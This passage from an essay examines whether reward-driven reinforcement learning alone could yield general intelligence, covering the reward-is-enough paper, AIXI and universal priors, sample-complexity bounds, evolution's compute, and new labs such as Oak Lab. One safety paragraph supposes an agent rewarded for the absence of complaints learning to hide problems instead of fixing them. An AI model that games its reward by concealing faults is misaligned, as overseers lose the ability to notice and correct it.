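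Reward training could have been essential even if it only sharpened existing skills. In the 200-step task described earlier, the model could already do each step with 0.9 reliability, but its pass@256 was practically zero. Raising the reliability of each step to 0.99 gives a pass@1 of 13%. This may be why studies of short problems tend to find sharpening, while studies of much longer problems seem to show new abilities. In either case, the models began with a large body of human mathematics, so their success does not show that reward could have produced the same proofs from random weights.

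## Is reward enough for general intelligence?

The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 had learned from human text before they learned from reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of a bolder claim, that pursuing reward could by itself produce perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up general intelligence. In one of its examples, an agent receives 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and found a company.

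### The argument step by step

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a cumulative reward can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In an environment as complex as the natural world, earning a lot of almost any reward takes many different abilities.
3. An agent that maximises its reward well in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
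4. Trial and error is the most general and scalable way to maximise reward, and a powerful enough learner will in practice become good at it.
5. Powerful reinforcement learning agents in rich environments could therefore amount to artificial general intelligence.

The *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is a claim about what a successful agent must be able to do, however it is built. The claim that an agent will acquire these abilities through trial and error is a separate conjecture, and lower bounds are relevant only to that conjecture. Silver and colleagues state that they offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency. They say that progress will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in assumptions, and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. The exponential bounds therefore don't contradict their paper, but Silver and colleagues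 don't estimate how much training would be needed.

The pebble collector shows how an environment can require an ability of the best agent without giving a learner any practical way to acquire it. Perhaps the best policy involves founding a company. But an agent that picks up pebbles by hand already gets a steady reward, and the early steps towards a company, such as renting an office, take time and bring in no pebbles. An agent that explores by occasional random actions would probably stay on the beach, like the diver who never finds the chest.

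Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward. For example, it can learn to predict its observations or watch how other agents behave. They also count teachers, toys and libraries as parts of an environment, and they accept that some knowledge has to be innate. A newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had time to learn, and a designer would have to supply such knowledge to an artificial agent. These concessions make the hypothesis more plausible but also broader than reward-only training, which excludes demonstrations and human data. An agent whose environment included a library could satisfy the hypothesis while learning most of what it knew from people.

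### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the idea into a research programme. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved beyond closed simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended, real-world problems. Language models trained on human data can handle a much broader range of problems. But Silver and Sutton think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because developers have nearly used up the best human data and because that data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions.

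Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Reward training depends heavily on the starting policy, so the human proofs may have made early successes common enough to learn from. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence for adding reward to human data, but it provides little evidence about reward alone.

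The essay proposes agents that learn continuously over months or years and act through computers and scientific instruments. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning based on an action's consequences rather than an expert's opinion of it. An expert might reject an unusual cake recipe that people would enjoy, so an agent rewarded by the expert would never discover it. A grounded reward would come from the people who eat the cake. To keep the agent useful, a neural network would choose the reward to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mixture based on the user's later satisfaction. The plan is not reward-only training, because it builds on existing technology and allows human feedback in the reward.

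Silver and Sutton acknowledge that some safety risks would rise. Agents that pursue long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they argue that an agent which keeps learning could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. They add that people could correct a faulty reward step by step, before a paperclip-making agent used up the Earth's resources, and that the time physical experiments take may slow self-improvement.

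Correcting a reward by trial and error works only if people notice the fault while they can still undo the damage. An agent rewarded for the absence of complaints might also learn to hide problems, which would raise its reward as much as solving them. The argument that slow real-world trials act as a brake is more convincing, but they also delay the agent's reward, by years if a drug trial takes that long.

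### Learning in every possible world

A learner that needed no human data and no knowledge of its surroundings would have to cope with whatever world it was in. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence in this spirit, as average performance over all environments that a computer program could simulate. As later work writes it, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

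The sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected return in ν, scaled between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. The policy with the highest score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined earlier. It assigns each environment a prior probability proportional to its weight, updates these probabilities as it receives observations, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

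No computer can run AIXI exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a program can compute the score only in the limit, so the score is hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights, which rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

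A preference for short programs works well for pure prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recalls that when a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, a predictor with this preference makes a number of errors that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant. The paper then proves that an agent that has to act has no such guarantee.

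Their proof gives AIXI a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. If the agent assigns this punishing world a probability of 99%, following the policy never lowers that probability, because the punishing world and the normal alternatives produce the same observations until the agent departs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects an average reward of at most 0.01 from departing, since it can get reward only if the punishing world isn't real. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects to receive more than 0.01 on average by doing so. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and misses the rest, AIXI gets 1/3 per bit indefinitely, although guessing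 by coin flip would average 1/2.

This prior still favors short programs, but in a strange programming language, where any program from the original language needs just seven extra bits. With a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score, and AIXI with a badly chosen prior gets nearly the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, and they attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. A modified agent, BayesExp, explores enough for its average shortfall to approach zero under any prior, but to do so it must take actions that it expects to sharply reduce its reward or be extremely dangerous.

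How long would learning take? Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a list of N candidate environments, one of which is real. Each candidate may depend on the entire history in any way at all. Their algorithm, MERL, repeats the following:

1. It looks for the two remaining candidates, and the policy, whose predicted returns differ most.
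2. If the difference is large enough to matter, it follows that policy for a while and compares the actual return with both predictions.
3. It discards a candidate once its errors add up to more than chance would explain.
4. If the remaining candidates all make similar predictions, it acts as if any one of them were true.

Ignoring logarithms, MERL acts poorly on at most about N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps, where γ is the discount factor. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better on every list of N environments. In their hard example there are N actions, and each candidate makes a different one slightly better than the rest, so trying an action tests only one candidate. If the list contains every program of up to 100 bits, N is about 2.5 × 10^30. (MERL's computation is also exponential in the horizon, and partial observation can make learning computationally hard even with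 few hidden states.)

For the class of all computable environments, no finite bound holds. For example, a machine has two buttons, and each day one of them pays out. A program stores a list of the right buttons for the next n days. For any agent, some list makes it wrong on at least half of those days on average, and n can be arbitrarily large. Experience doesn't help, because every possible continuation of the list is still in the class. An agent can learn from the past only if it treats some futures as less likely than others before it has evidence against them.

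In some environments, an agent also can't recover from a single mistake. If one button leads to reward forever and the other to none, an agent that knows nothing has to guess, and it can't use what it learns to correct a wrong guess. Lattimore and colleagues point out that an agent can even do better on sample complexity by jumping into such a trap, because once it is there, none of its actions is worse than the best one available.

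Silver and colleagues set such universal theories aside as incomputable and make their claim about learning in a given environment. This is reasonable, but it requires the agent's assumptions to suit the environment. In an MDP with few states, for example, one observation rules out many candidates, so the amount of exploration needed grows far more slowly than N. A neural network with random weights has some useful assumptions built into its design, and pretraining supplies many more. Experiments, rather than the general theory, would have to show whether a network without pretraining has strong enough assumptions to learn from the real world with a feasible amount of exploration.

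### What evolution shows

Evolution is the best evidence that something like reward alone can produce general intelligence. It produced people without demonstrations, human data or a shaped reward. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, which natural selection optimises through mutation and recombination.

Evolution optimised the copying of genes into the next generation, not intelligence. Roitblat makes this point, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, a reply to the reward-is-enough paper. Bacteria and grasses copy their genes very well without brains. They live in the same complex natural world as we do, so a rich environment and a simple reward evidently don't always require general intelligence. Silver and colleagues could answer that different bodies and habitats require different abilities,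 such as echolocation in bats. But then the choice of body and habitat matters a good deal, and a designer would have to get it right.

Evolution also had advantages that a learner with a sparse reward lacks. A slightly better eye can lead to slightly more offspring, so selection could often build on small improvements. Predators and prey improved together, much as opponents do in self-play. Evolution ran its trials in parallel across the whole planet, without needing a simulator.

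Researchers have estimated how much computation evolution used by counting the operations performed in animals' nervous systems. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons, Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10^41 operations. The range in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) works out to roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. A data centre performing 10^21 operations per second would take about three trillion years to reach Cotra's figure, not counting the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings.

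These figures are not lower bounds, because engineers could select for intelligence directly, and an agent that learns within its lifetime gets more information from each life than selection based only on number of offspring. But evolution may also have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet even if it almost never does so elsewhere. Evolution therefore shows that intelligence can arise this way, but not that anyone could have the resources to repeat the process.

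A child starts with an evolved brain and learns from parents, teachers and books, so counting only the 630 million or so seconds in twenty years of childhood makes human learning look much less demanding than it is. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest that evolution may explain the baby's brain and trial-and-error learning the adult's. In machine learning terms, the child resembles a pretrained model with plenty of demonstrations, and most of the pretraining happened long before the child was born.

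### Is the claim too loose to test?

Roitblat considers the argument circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

The charge fits the hypothesis better than the conjecture. Silver and colleagues regard the claim that a reward can be chosen to produce any given behaviour as true but weak. They go further and predict that many different simple rewards would produce similar abilities in the same rich environment. One could test this by training some agents to collect pebbles and others to save energy in one simulated world, then comparing what they had learned to do. The conjecture that learning will succeed in practice is also a real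 prediction, but it doesn't specify how much experience the agent will need. If an agent fails after a trillion steps, a defender can always say that it needed more steps, a richer world or a better algorithm. Making the conjecture testable would require naming the environment, the reward and the amount of experience in advance.

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward only selects among behaviours that already exist, so a mouse put in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar. He argues that AlphaZero's designers did much of the intelligent work when they represented a game as board positions, legal moves and a tree to search, and that a general agent would have to formulate problems for itself.

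The objection goes too far as a claim about novelty, because a short list of elementary moves can combine into an enormous number of strategies, and AlphaZero found some that surprised experts. An agent doesn't always need the designer's representation either, since MuZero learned its own model of each game. The objection is stronger as a claim about how much searching an agent must do. The designers' choices removed most of the behaviours that an agent would otherwise have to search through, and a general agent can't rely on anyone to do that for each new problem.

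### Can one number express every goal?

In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Singh and Precup from the reward-is-enough paper, proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both. Each junction gives one reward for left and another for right. The returns for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as the returns for left-right and right-left, because both totals contain each of the four rewards once. So the two correct routes can't both earn more than the two wrong ones.

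The remedy is to let the reward depend on earlier events and give 1 point if the second turn matches the first. Silver and colleagues' framework already allows this, because everything the environment sends the agent may depend on the whole history.

Absolute priorities are harder to express. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses a million, a robot gains by accepting an extra one-in-ten-million risk of a collision for one more delivery. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero, so no finite penalty can put safety first without exception. Many people would accept a very small risk, however.

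This limits how precisely anyone could direct an agent trained on reward, but it hardly weakens the hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing some reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older *reward hypothesis*, the speculation that rewards can represent all goals.

### Who builds the world?

The pebble example is meant to show that the reward needs no careful design. Silver and Sutton add that the real world has many usable signals, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels.

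Such signals are easy to find, but many would be hard to learn from. Atmospheric carbon dioxide changes over years and hardly responds to anything one agent does, so an agent would struggle to work out which of its actions had helped. Profit responds faster, but a network with random weights would send gibberish to an enormous number of customers before it made a sale.

In a simulator, the agent's early failures would have little consequence. But someone has to build the simulator, and it has to contain whatever the agent is supposed to learn, as the XLand agents' narrow skills show. People may therefore have to put their knowledge into the environment instead of the training data, which might be no less work.

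### Current attempts

Some researchers want to bring reward into pretraining. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have a language model write a short chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is

log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. This gives the model a graded score wherever it is applied, with no need for a separate checker. On a set of mathematics and science tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from an average of 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the lead over the ordinarily pretrained model shrank to 2.6 percentage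 points.

RLP is not reward-only training. The models had already been through pretraining, and the human text serves as the answer key for every reward.

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to apply their skill at algorithms in obscure programming languages. They suspect that ordinary pretraining ties reasoning too closely to memorised knowledge. They propose training reasoning from scratch by reinforcement learning on a series of artificial tasks, then transferring it to natural language. A retrieval system with a large external memory would supply the facts. The reasoning stage could qualify as reward-only if its rewards contained no hints, though the choice of tasks is a borderline form of help. The complete system would not qualify, because its knowledge would come from outside the reward.

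Ineffable Intelligence has the strictest stated plan. Its cofounder David Silver had long argued that reinforcement learning was the only route to AI that surpasses human knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn calls Europe's largest ever seed investment. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the automatically discovered learning rule that beat rules designed by humans on Atari, will lead its reinforcement learning work.

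Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the goal is a "superlearner" that discovers everything from motor skills to science through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. In its weights and data, such an agent fits the definition of reward-only training. But they also say it will learn in "a world built to teach it". If that world only offers tasks of suitable difficulty, this is a borderline case, like XLand. If it rewards each step towards language or physics, its builders will have shaped the reward.

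Richard Sutton, who wrote both papers with Silver, has taken a different direction. He and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as developing intelligence from experience rather than from large data sets. Their *big world hypothesis*, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. If they are right, realizability, the assumption behind many of the positive theorems, never holds exactly in the real world. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of building a world to teach an agent.

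Sutton had already outlined a design. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents it as reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world. Every part of the agent keeps learning, each weight has its own adjustable learning rate, and the agent continually forms new abstractions. An agent can learn to predict its own observations under reward-only training, so Oak Lab's approach seems to fit the definition, provided its agents start from random weights and nobody shapes their rewards.

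Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. That would reduce the energy used for computation but not the time needed to gather experience. An agent that made ten decisions a second in the real world would need more than 600 years to take the 200 billion steps that each XLand agent took in simulation. Oak Lab's agents would therefore have to learn far more from each step than today's agents do. Sutton seems to agree, since The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.
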